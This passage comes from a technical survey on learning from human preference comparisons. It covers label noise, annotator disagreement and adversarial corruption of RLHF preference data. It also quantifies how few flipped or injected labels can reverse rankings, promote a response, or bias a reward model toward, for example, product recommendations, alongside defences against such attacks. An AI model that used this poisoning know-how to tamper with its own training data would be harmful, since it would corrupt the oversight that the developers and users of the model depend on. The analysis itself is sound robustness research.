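Their remedy is pessimism. Collect every $\theta$ that the bound allows given the data, value each policy by the worst of them, and choose the policy whose worst case is best. For linear scores, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from the estimated score:

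$$\hat\theta\cdot(\phi-v)\;-\;f\cdot\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi-v)\big\rVert.$$

Here $f$ is the right-hand side of the bound, $\phi$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses, and $v$ is a reference embedding, needed because only differences between scores are meaningful. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common embedding in the data as $v$. The penalty is small for responses that differ from the reference in ways that annotators often judged, and large for the rest. Suppose one response has an estimated score of 3.0 and a penalty of 2.5, and another has a score of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.4. The first has the higher estimated score, but subtracting the penalties leaves it with 0.5 and the second with 1.6, so the pessimistic method chooses the second.

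With this change, the policy's shortfall in the four-response problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. In general, the shortfall is at most $f$ times a measure of how well the comparisons cover the best policy's responses. The data need not cover poor responses well, since underrating those does no harm. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. But if annotators never judged anything resembling the best responses, the bound gives no useful guarantee, and the pessimistic policy will tend to avoid those responses. The same formula can be used to choose which comparisons to collect next, by finding the pairs whose difference in embedding is least covered so far.

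Nobody can compute the pessimistic score exactly for a neural reward model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF is a practical substitute, because it discourages unfamiliar responses. It is only a loose substitute, since the KL penalty depends on how probable a response is under the reference model, whereas the pessimistic penalty depends on which differences between responses annotators have judged. If a response is probable under the reference model but differs from the compared ones in some untested way, it receives almost no KL penalty, and training can still favor it because its score is overestimated.

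## Random error, disagreement and deliberate corruption

The guarantees for Rank Centrality, maximum likelihood and pessimistic training all assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real labels can depart from it because an annotator made a mistake, because an annotator holds a view the developer didn't expect, or because someone is trying to change the model. More data will average out mistakes but won't remove a real difference of opinion, and an attacker may supply some of the extra data.

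### One label, three explanations

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of response pairs on which annotators disagree. In one, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The first response rejects physical discipline, and the second lists some methods. Suppose a developer expects annotators to choose the first response, but one chooses the second. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button. They may have thought the question was about holding a dog back on its lead, and found the first response preachy. Or they may want a model that goes along with harmful requests, and have labelled a few hundred similar pairs the same way. The dataset's entry for this pair is identical in each case, because it records only the prompt, the two responses and which one the annotator chose.

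Even someone who knew the true scores could not always tell whether a label was false. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a label that is equally likely, before anyone sees it, to be faithful or reversed. They prove that the best possible guess about which it is will be wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(|r_A-r_B|)}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 1 below its rival still wins 27% of comparisons, and one with an equal score wins 50%. These ordinary wins make reversed labels hard to identify, and reversals are harder still to identify because they are usually rarer than faithful labels. If 10% of labels are reversed and A scores 1 above B, a label for B has only a 23% chance of being a reversal. If A scores 4 above B, that chance rises to 86%.

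Luo and colleagues also show that gaps somewhat larger than the logarithm of the number of comparisons are enough to identify every reversal from one label per pair. For 20,000 comparisons the logarithm is about 9.9, and with a gap of that size the better response wins 99.995% of the time. If a fixed share of the gaps stays bounded as the dataset grows, no method can find all the reversals. More evidence can help. Asking the same annotator again tests for a slip, and asking others shows whether they share the view. The annotator's other labels may also reveal a pattern.

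### What each model lets an adversary do

To prove anything about wrong labels, researchers have to specify which comparisons can change and who chooses them. Four models cover most of the work:

| Model | What can change | Limit | What the adversary knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flips | Any label, by chance | Each label flips with probability $\eta$ | There is no adversary |
| $\varepsilon$-fraction corruption | Whole comparisons, including the responses | A share $\varepsilon$ of the dataset | All the clean data and the training method |
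| Chosen flips | Existing labels only | $K$ labels | All the clean data and the training method |
| Data injection | Nothing existing, but new comparisons join the dataset | $K$ additions | Anything from the general topic to the whole dataset |

Theorists usually assume the adversary sees everything, because a guarantee against such an adversary also holds against a weaker one. A real annotator sees only the pairs they are assigned, and someone who uploads a poisoned dataset may not know what other data the developer will combine it with.

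Flipping $K$ chosen comparisons is a special case of $\varepsilon$-fraction corruption, with $\varepsilon$ equal to $K$ divided by the size of the dataset. If $K$ is fixed, $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the dataset grows. A flip changes the margin between two responses more than an added comparison does, because it takes a win from one response and gives it to the other. If A leads B by 60 wins to 40, an adversary needs 11 flips or 21 added comparisons to put B ahead.

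Other models fall between purely random error and unrestricted corruption. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the pair, so some kinds of comparison have more errors than others. In *CURATRON*, Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024) let an adversary change entries of the preference matrix in any direction and by any amount, but limit how many entries it can change for each response.

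*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each source of labels, whether a person or a model, has a total bias of at most $\omega$. The total is the sum, over all comparisons, of the distance between the source's probability of choosing a response and the ideal probability. An annotator who is 5 percentage points too likely to pick the longer response reaches a total of 50 after 1,000 comparisons. The definition covers both differences in taste and deliberate bias.

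Shi and colleagues study a policy that learns over $T$ rounds, with labels from $M$ sources in each. They prove that in the worst case no algorithm can keep the policy's total shortfall below the larger of $\sqrt{T/M}$ and the budget $\omega$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Additional sources reduce only the first term. With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 50, the two terms are equal at four sources, and adding more annotators with the same bias beyond that helps little.

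### What random flips do to a ranking

Suppose A truly beats B with probability $p$, and each label then flips with probability $\eta$. A wins in the data either because A really won and the label survived, or because A lost and the label flipped:

$$(1-\eta)p+\eta(1-p)=(1-2\eta)p+\eta.$$

Subtracting one half from this gives $(1-2\eta)(p-\tfrac12)$. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, this has the same sign as $p-\tfrac12$, so the response that should win more often still does, but by a smaller margin. With $p=0.9$ and $\eta=0.2$, the observed probability is 0.74, and the score gap, which is the log-odds, falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

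When annotators compare every pair equally often, the whole ranking also stays the same, because the flips pull every Borda score towards one half by the same factor. When they compare only some pairs, the ranking can change, because flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. At $\eta=0.2$, no observed gap can exceed 1.39. Suppose four responses have true scores A = 4, B = 0, C = 2 and D = 3.5, and annotators compare only A–B, B–C and C–D. With unlimited labels and 20% random flips, the gap between A and B appears as 1.32. The gaps from B to C and from C to D appear as 0.99 and 0.80, which puts D 1.79 above B. The fitted model therefore ranks D above A, although every compared pair is still in the right order.

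Even when the order is correct, smaller reward gaps make the policy trained by RLHF favor the higher-ranked response less strongly. If the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, and $\beta=0.5$, a gap of 2.20 makes the trained policy 81 times as likely to produce A as B. A gap of 1.05 makes it about 8 times as likely.

Random flips also make labels less informative. At a flip rate of $\eta$, it takes about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels as without flips to tell which of two nearly equal responses is better. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6.3 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. With a dataset of fixed size, the damage should therefore grow slowly at first and quickly as the flip rate approaches one half.

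### Random flips in language model training

Experiments broadly support this. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model generated pairs of summaries and chat responses, and the reward model labelled them. The researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels before training with DPO, then measured how often the trained model's output scored higher than the starting model's.

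Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but harmed the model at 50%, where the labels carry no information. A stronger KL penalty did not protect the model.

Gao and colleagues also tried two kinds of noise that mostly affect near-ties, one that draws labels with Bradley-Terry-style randomness and one that adds random errors to the scores. At equal noise rates, all three kinds lowered performance by similar amounts. Removing pairs with small score gaps raised performance for these two kinds, even when it discarded more than half the data, but it did not help with uniform flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones.

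Later studies flipped labels in existing preference datasets. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and compared it with the same model trained by DPO on unflipped labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports win rates against the starting model. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, measured how often a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's HH data put test pairs in the right order. All the results here are for standard DPO:

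| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, random flips: win rate against clean-label DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, random flips: win rate against starting model | 85.4 | – | 80.4 | – | 69.8 |
| Cho and colleagues, random flips: accuracy | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
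| Cho and colleagues, length-dependent flips: accuracy | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

When preference labels are flipped at random, later increases in the flip rate generally do more harm than earlier ones. Training methods that correct for a known or estimated flip rate can undo some of this harm.

The percentages in the last three studies understate the total noise, because the researchers flipped labels in data that already contained errors. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping a random 20% leaves 32% wrong, not 40%, since some flips correct existing errors. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by defining their reward model as correct, but this also removed any real disagreement between people.

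### Flips that someone has placed

The calculation for random flips works because every pair loses information at the same rate, but an adversary can concentrate flips on a few pairs. If a dataset has 1,000 pairs with 100 labels each, and A leads B by 70 to 30 in one pair, flipping 21 of A's wins makes the count 49 to 51. This reverses the result by changing 0.021% of the labels in the dataset. Independent flips would reverse that pair on average only if $\eta$ exceeded one half. A low overall error rate therefore doesn't ensure that the result for any particular pair is correct, and when each pair has only one label, a single flip reverses it.

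Label flips can also consistently favor one kind of response. Cho and colleagues flipped labels according to response length, so that the data favored shorter responses. Flipping 10% of labels this way reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 51.7%, little better than guessing, while the same number of random flips reduced it by one percentage point. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as the flip rate rose, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but length-dependent flips did more damage than random ones at every rate tested.

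Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with linear scores, where they could compare the estimated direction of preference with the true one. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, DPO's estimate was about 22 degrees off when labels were flipped at random and 34 degrees off when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to true preference. With correct labels, the error was about 9 degrees in both designs.

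Gao and colleagues concluded that the effect of noise depends on its rate, not its type. That conclusion holds for the types they tested, none of which favoured a particular kind of response. A length rule is also not a serious attack, since an adversary seeking a specific behaviour could choose labels more carefully, as in experiments on targeted poisoning.

### How often annotators agree

How many labels are wrong in practice is usually judged from how often two annotators give the same answer. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed 73% of the time. That rate ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest, and rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed the pairs.

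An agreement rate of 73% is consistent with different rates of labeling error. If every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently misses it with probability $\eta$, two annotators agree with probability $(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2$. This equals 0.73 when $\eta$ is about 0.16, so about 16% of labels are wrong, not 27%. Annotators would also agree 73% of the time if they split evenly on 54% of pairs, as a matter of taste, and never made a mistake on the rest.

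Majority voting can help distinguish the two explanations. If annotators disagree because they make independent mistakes, the majority of three should agree with an outsider as reliable as each of them 79% of the time, up from 73% for one annotator. If they disagree because their tastes are evenly split, voting should make no difference. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, which is closer to the first prediction. This may not hold for other tasks, though, because summaries have a fairly well-defined purpose and the researchers worked closely with their annotators.

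Agreement on newer tasks is no higher. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa, which measure agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, were both a little above 0.4. Agreement was highest for law and lowest for the arts. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56.0% agreement on which of two arguments is more persuasive.

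Much of this disagreement seems to be about taste. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets that kept each annotator's individual judgement, and found that opinions diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They classified the reasons for disagreement in a sample of these pairs, allowing several reasons for each. Differences in response length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear prompts to about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. The researchers agreed only moderately on these classifications (kappa was just under 0.6).

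An annotator forced to choose between two responses may also find both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to prompts about local issues, with three people per prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support. They give the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

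Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as evidence of several valid cultural perspectives. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so independently and at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer, but it isn't evidence that they divide along cultural lines. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of cultural division.

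Other labels reflect no settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated the same response more than once. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where a repeated rating changed by at least 15 points out of 100. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to opinions formed on the spot.

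Such inconsistency does not always behave like random flips. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The less consistent annotators were more permissive as well as noisier, so adding more of them would not average out this difference.

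### Who gets filtered out

Developers often deal with unusual labels by removing them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five judgements per pair on a six-point scale, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The weighted kappa was 0.890, compared with 0.389 for the unfiltered HelpSteer2 judgements that Zhang and colleagues studied. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering, and the two datasets used different rating methods. But filtering alone can greatly raise agreement. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so the retained labels would agree perfectly.

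The main objection is that such filters remove minority preferences along with mistakes. Suppose 20% of annotators consistently prefer a blunter style of answer. If three random annotators label each pair and the developer keeps the majority verdict, the blunter answer wins only 10% of the time. With five annotators, that falls to 6%, so adding annotators to check each label further reduces the minority's influence. Removing annotators entirely can have a similar effect. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) describes a panel of six from which the researchers excluded one person, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the remaining five. Every panel has a member who agrees least with the others, and a low score does not show whether that person was careless or had different standards.

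Filtering annotators can also change the verdicts. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority judgement of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether this would produce a better reward model. Because they filtered on self-consistency, someone who consistently disagreed with the majority could still pass, whereas a filter based on agreement with others would remove that person.

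Defenders of filtering can reply that a developer can send flagged comparisons to a reviewer instead of deleting them. The workload looks manageable. In language model experiments by Luo and colleagues, the detection method caught about 30% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the others. At those rates, a dataset of 20,000 comparisons with 20% flipped would produce roughly 3,100 flags, of which about 1,200 would be real flips. At a few dollars each, reviewing them all would cost far less than collecting the dataset again. It would also save most of the 1,900 or so correct labels that automatic deletion would remove.

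Review usually catches slips. It works less well for minority views, because the reviewer may share the majority's view and simply confirm it. The developer has to decide beforehand how to treat a label that is unusual but sincere, for example whether to keep both answers. Written reasons help here, and Wang and colleagues required one or two sentences with every judgement. But an attacker can write a plausible reason, and an annotator with a sincere view can exaggerate it to gain influence.

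To detect either, a reviewer needs to see what else the same person submitted, which not every dataset allows. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from their labels across many pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Only MultiPref identifies its annotators, so for HelpSteer2 the study had to use each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator.

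## How much corruption a ranking can survive

Honest comparisons can expose false ones by contradicting them. Whether a contradiction appears depends on where the altered pairs lie in the comparison graph. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) works out exactly when the true weights remain recoverable. The paper assumes an adversary who knows the true weights and all the honest data, and who can add compared pairs, delete them or change their results. The adversary corrupts whole pairs, and so controls the observed win rate on any altered pair, however many labels that pair has.

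### A change that leaves no trace

Take five responses, A to E, with weights of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, each divided by 70. Annotators have compared seven of the ten pairs, often enough for the observed win rates to match the true probabilities. An adversary who wants to promote A and B changes only the three pairs that join them to the other responses:

| Pair | True win rate of the first response | Win rate after corruption |
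|---|---|---|
| A–B | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A–C | 33.3% | 63.6% |
| A–D | 33.3% | 63.6% |
| B–D | 50.0% | 77.8% |
| C–D | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| C–E | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| D–E | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The altered data fit the weights (14, 28, 8, 8, 12)/70 perfectly. A rises from last place to second, and E falls from first to third. The ratios within each group have not changed. B still has twice the weight of A, and E still has one and a half times the weight of C or D.

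On each of the three altered pairs, the adversary has multiplied the odds by 3.5, which is the same as adding 1.25 to the scores of A and B. Checking that the odds multiply to 1 around every loop can't detect this. A loop that leaves the group of A and B has to return to it, so a factor of 1/3.5 cancels each factor of 3.5. On the loop from A to C to D and back to A, the odds are now 7/4, 1 and 4/7, and their product is still 1.

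Suppose the adversary alters only A–C and B–D. The loops through A–D no longer multiply to 1, so a careful analyst would notice the inconsistency. But the data could now mean either that the true weights hold and A–C and B–D are false, or that the adversary's weights hold and only A–D is false. An analyst who prefers the explanation with fewer false pairs will choose the wrong one.

### The majority condition

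Any division of the responses into two groups is called a cut, and the pairs that join the two groups cross it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels on every clean pair, the true weights are identifiable if and only if every cut $(S, V\setminus S)$ satisfies

$$|E_{\text{clean}}(S, V\setminus S)| \;>\; |E_{\text{corrupt}}(S, V\setminus S)|.$$

Here $V$ is the set of responses, $S$ is one of the two groups, and the two sides are the numbers of clean and corrupted pairs that cross the cut.

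The condition is necessary because without it, an adversary could use the trick in the example. If half the pairs across some cut fit the true weights and half fit the adversary's, the data would look the same if the two sets of weights were swapped, so no method could tell which half was corrupted.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two different sets of weights each matched most of the pairs across every cut. We can sort the responses into groups within which both sets give the same ratios between weights. A pair that joins two of these groups can match at most one of the sets, because the sets give it different odds. The two sets therefore can't both match most of the pairs across the cut that separates one group from the rest, which contradicts the assumption.

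A developer can't check this condition by looking at the data. In the five-response example, all three pairs across the cut are false, yet the dataset looks like clean data generated from the adversary's weights instead of the true ones. The theorem is useful only to someone with an independent reason to believe that corruption is limited, such as knowing how many pairs any one annotator could have affected.

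The theorem also shows why the shape of the comparison graph matters. If a single pair joins two fully compared groups, corrupting that pair makes the groups' relative ranking unidentifiable. Adding links helps only if there are many of them. Take two groups of 50 responses, with every pair compared inside each group and each response also compared with one partner in the other group. That makes 2,500 pairs, of which 50 cross between the groups. An adversary can reverse the majority of the crossing pairs by altering 26 of them, about 1% of all pairs, while altering at most one of any response's 50 pairs. When Agarwal and colleagues looked for datasets to test, they found that two standard ones, GIF and YouTube, were even more vulnerable, with cuts where one corrupted pair was enough to break the condition.

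### One quarter of each response's pairs

Random comparison graphs have no such weak points. Suppose chance selects each of the possible pairs among $n$ responses with probability $p$, so that each response has about $np$ opponents, and suppose the adversary can alter at most a share $\gamma$ of the pairs at each response. About $s(n-s)p$ pairs cross a cut with $s$ responses on the smaller side, and the adversary can alter at most about $\gamma s np$ of them. Clean pairs stay in the majority if

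$$\gamma\, s\, np \;<\; \tfrac12\, s(n-s)p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma < \tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{s}{n}\right).$$

For a cut around a single response, the limit is almost one half. The limit is lowest, at one quarter, when the groups are equal in size, because half of each response's pairs then cross the cut and the adversary needs to alter half of those. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp if annotators have compared enough random pairs (a large enough multiple of $n\log n$). With high probability, the weights are identifiable when $\gamma$ is slightly below 1/4, and some choice of corruptions makes them unidentifiable when $\gamma$ is slightly above it.

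The limit on corruption applies to each response separately, and a limit on the total number of corrupted pairs would protect the ranking much less. If 1,000 responses are each compared with 20 others, there are 10,000 pairs. An adversary who concentrates on one response can corrupt a majority of its pairs by altering 11, or 0.11% of the total, and can then put that response anywhere in the ranking.

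Below the threshold, a proposed set of weights is easy to check, because only the true weights match more than three quarters of the pairs at every response. The margin can be thin, since a wrong set may match almost three quarters. Finding the true weights is harder.

### Finding false pairs from loops

If the adversary alters only A–C in the example, the loop through A, C and D has a product of 3.5, so at least one of its three pairs must be false, but this loop alone isn't enough to tell which. However, A–D is also in a consistent loop with B, and C–D is in a consistent loop with E, whereas every loop containing A–C is inconsistent.

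Agarwal and colleagues turn this reasoning into a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently because every constraint is a weighted sum. Each pair $e$ receives a suspicion level $x(e)$ between 0 and 1, and the program minimises the total suspicion subject to two conditions:

- The levels around every short inconsistent loop must add up to at least 1, because the loop contains a false pair.
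- The levels at each response must add up to no more than a set share of its number of pairs, because the adversary's budget per response is limited.

Without the second condition, which makes no sense for a graph this small, the program would give A–C a level of 1 and every other pair 0. In larger graphs, the program may spread the suspicion over several pairs. The method therefore deletes every pair whose level is at least $\log(np)/(5\log n)$, which is about 0.09 for 1,000 responses with 20 opponents each. It then fits the remaining pairs with a spectral method similar to Rank Centrality.

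The low cut-off removes some clean pairs, but the proof depends on it. If a badly corrupted pair survived, then with high probability enough clean pairs would also survive to connect its two responses by a short path. The path and the corrupted pair would form an inconsistent loop of at most $4+\log n/\log(np)$ pairs. Every pair in the loop would have a level below the cut-off, so the levels would add up to less than 1, which the first condition rules out for an inconsistent loop.

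The guarantee holds when

$$\gamma \;\le\; \frac{\log(np)}{125\,\log n}.$$

This limit never exceeds 0.8%, even when annotators compare every pair, so it is at least 31 times lower than the 25% at which identification becomes impossible. With 1,000 responses and 20 opponents each, the limit is 0.35%. In that case the theorem allows no corruption, because 0.35% of 20 is less than one pair. Each response would need about 170 opponents, or 85,000 pairs in total, before the theorem covered one false pair per response. When corruption stays within the limit, though, the error still shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n/L}$, where $L$ is the number of labels per pair, as it does for honest data.

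In experiments, the pruning method worked at corruption rates much higher than the proven limit, which is about 0.4% for the kind of graph tested. Agarwal and colleagues generated 50 items with about eight opponents each and roughly 1,560 labels per pair. They then altered pairs across a random cut so that half the items appeared to share only 2% of the total weight. They tested corruption rates from 5% to 25%, with 50 trials at each. The pruning method's error stayed level until the rate became large, while the errors of maximum likelihood and of the spectral method alone grew steadily.

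They found similar results with two real datasets, Sushi (16 items) and Irish (12 items). Both contain full rankings, so the researchers could calculate a win rate for every pair and draw random graphs from these rates. The false pairs were artificial, and the "true" weights were estimates from the uncorrupted data. In another test, the adversary added random false pairs, and the pruning method again did better than the others. None of these attacks was designed to defeat the pruning method, so the experiments don't show that it can withstand the theorem's all-knowing adversary at such high rates.

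All this requires many labels per pair, because honest labels also produce contradictions by chance. Suppose three responses have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and annotators label each pair once. The labels have a 20% chance of forming a loop, in which each response beats one of the others and loses to the other. The formal test allows for such chance effects, so for 1,000 responses whose weights differ by at most a factor of two, it can't flag any loop of three until each pair has about 1,550 labels. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) instead uses groups of three to gauge how reliable a whole ranking is. The paper does so because theoretical guarantees depend on quantities, such as the spectral gap, that can't be determined from the observed data. Such a check can measure noise, but it would miss the coordinated change in the five-response example, because that change adds no inconsistency.

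### When whole annotators are corrupt

An adversary who recruits annotators controls some of the labels on many pairs, but all of the labels on few or none. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies this case. "Byzantine" is a distributed computing term for participants who may behave in any way. In its model, honest annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, while corrupt ones know the true weights, the ranking method and every honest vote, and can coordinate.

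Rank Centrality has no defence against corrupt annotators. Datar and colleagues prove that if a constant share of annotators always vote for the worse response, then for some item weights the method's error never goes to zero, however large the dataset. In simulations with 200 items, this strategy made the ranking essentially random when about 30% of annotators were corrupt.

The remedy relies on patterns in each annotator's votes. A single vote for the worse response could be an ordinary upset, but twenty such votes from the same person are hard to explain by chance. For each response, a panel of annotators judges it against all its opponents. For every possible assignment of plus and minus signs to the opponents, the method adds up each annotator's votes with those signs and compares the totals with the median. If more annotators lie far from the median than chance would explain, the method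 removes those annotators. Twenty opponents give about a million sign patterns, so a faster version splits the opponents into small groups and checks each group separately.

With enough annotators per pair, the error goes to zero as the number of responses grows, as long as the share of corrupt annotators is below half by some fixed margin. No method can tolerate corruption of exactly half, because the corrupt annotators could vote as honest ones would under a false set of weights, and there would be no way to tell which half was corrupt.

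The limit is one half for corrupt annotators but a quarter for corrupted pairs because an adversary who chooses pairs can concentrate all the corruption on one cut. Corrupt annotators can vote only on the pairs they receive, so if the developer assigns annotators at random, the corrupt ones are usually a minority on each pair. The theorem about corrupted pairs is also a poor fit for corrupt annotators. If 5% of annotators are corrupt and each pair has 20 labels, 64% of pairs contain at least one corrupt vote, and treating all of these pairs as false would leave clean pairs in the minority.

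The guarantee is weak at practical sizes. Datar and colleagues calculate that, with the thresholds used in the proof, the fast method would remove no annotators and behave exactly like Rank Centrality unless there were more than $10^{21}$ items. They therefore lowered the thresholds for their experiments. The modified method had about half the error of Rank Centrality when corrupt annotators all voted according to the same arbitrary ranking, the most effective strategy tried against it. On rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, it gave more accurate weights in most conditions, but the order improved only slightly because five of the ten kinds were almost equally popular.

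Like other filters, the method may remove annotators who sincerely share a minority taste, because its model has only one set of true weights.

### One pair per prompt

Many preference datasets contain a single pair of responses for each prompt, so each prompt's comparison graph has one edge, one cut and no loops. An adversary who reverses that pair's label has corrupted every comparison across the cut, and the result is identical to uncorrupted data in which the other response is better. Collecting a hundred thousand such prompts doesn't help, because each is just as easy to corrupt.

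Asking each annotator to rank several responses yields more pairwise comparisons, but the additional pairs provide no way to detect a false judgement. When InstructGPT's annotators ranked nine responses, each ranking produced 36 pairs, and each response appeared in eight of them. If 36 different people had each labelled one pair, an adversary would have needed to control at least four of a response's eight pairs to make its position unidentifiable. But one person produced all 36, and someone who moves the worst response to the top still submits an ordinary ranking. No ranking can place A above B, B above C and C above A, so the pairs taken from it never contradict one another, whether or not the annotator was honest.

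Evidence of corruption therefore has to come from other annotators or from other prompts. Suppose 10% of annotators are malicious and the developer assigns annotators to pairs at random. With one label per pair, the malicious annotators decide 10% of pairs, but they hold a majority on only 2.8% of panels of three. They can still affect more than 2.8% of pairs, because honest annotators disagree. If honest annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, three of them choose B by majority in 22% of cases. Replacing one of the three with someone who always votes for B raises this to 51%. Overlapping judgements also allow other defences, such as repairing a preference matrix by assuming it has a low-rank structure.

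The other prompts matter because a reward model uses the same parameters $\theta$ for all of them. With linear scores, the log-odds of a comparison equal $\theta\cdot(\phi_A-\phi_B)$, where $\phi$ is a response's embedding. Around a loop of comparisons, the embedding differences add up to zero, so the log-odds must too. The same check applies to any comparisons whose embedding differences add up to zero under some set of nonzero weights, even if no two of them share a prompt. With 4,000 features and 20,000 comparisons, there are at least 16,000 independent checks. But each comparison usually has only one label, so a contradiction shows up only when many comparisons test the same features.

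A feature that few comparisons test is like a cut that few pairs cross. Suppose only 50 of 20,000 comparisons pair a response that recommends a certain product with one that doesn't, and honest annotators always prefer the one that doesn't. Flipping 26 of those labels, or 0.13% of the dataset, would reverse the majority and leave almost everything else unchanged. This is an analogy, since the majority theorem doesn't cover scores predicted from text. But the connectivity measure that Pukdee and colleagues define for reward models is also low when the training pairs barely test a difference that matters later.

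### How fragile are public leaderboards?

Leaderboards that rank whole language models by users' votes have the overlap that training data lack. Many people compare the same models, and the comparison graph is dense. Even so, the top position can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading model:

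| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
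| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Influential votes were identified with an approximation, then removed, and the ranking was recalculated exactly. The changes in the ranking are therefore certain, but removing a smaller set of votes might also have changed it.

In Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it from second place to first. These votes had an unusually large influence on the fit because they were upsets across a wide gap in scores. They may have been mistakes, or the weaker models may have given better answers.

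Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also ranks only six models, with an average of 224 human votes per pair, while the Chatbot Arena sample has 64 models and about 29 votes per pair. This makes it hard to tell whether the robustness comes from the quality of the votes or their number. Rankings based on a language model's judgements were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on people's.

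A ranking can change leader and stay almost the same overall, as when the top two models have nearly equal scores, which they did in Chatbot Arena. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that three flipped votes were enough to change the leader there. But 30 flips, chosen to do as much damage as possible to the whole order, reversed less than 1% of all pairs of models, and random flips had almost no effect. The paper also applies a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model must overtake its rival by more than the confidence intervals. Across seven datasets, including two from sport, this took 13 times as many changes on average. For the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in Chatbot Arena, the number of flips rose from 1 to 12, still only 0.02% of the votes.

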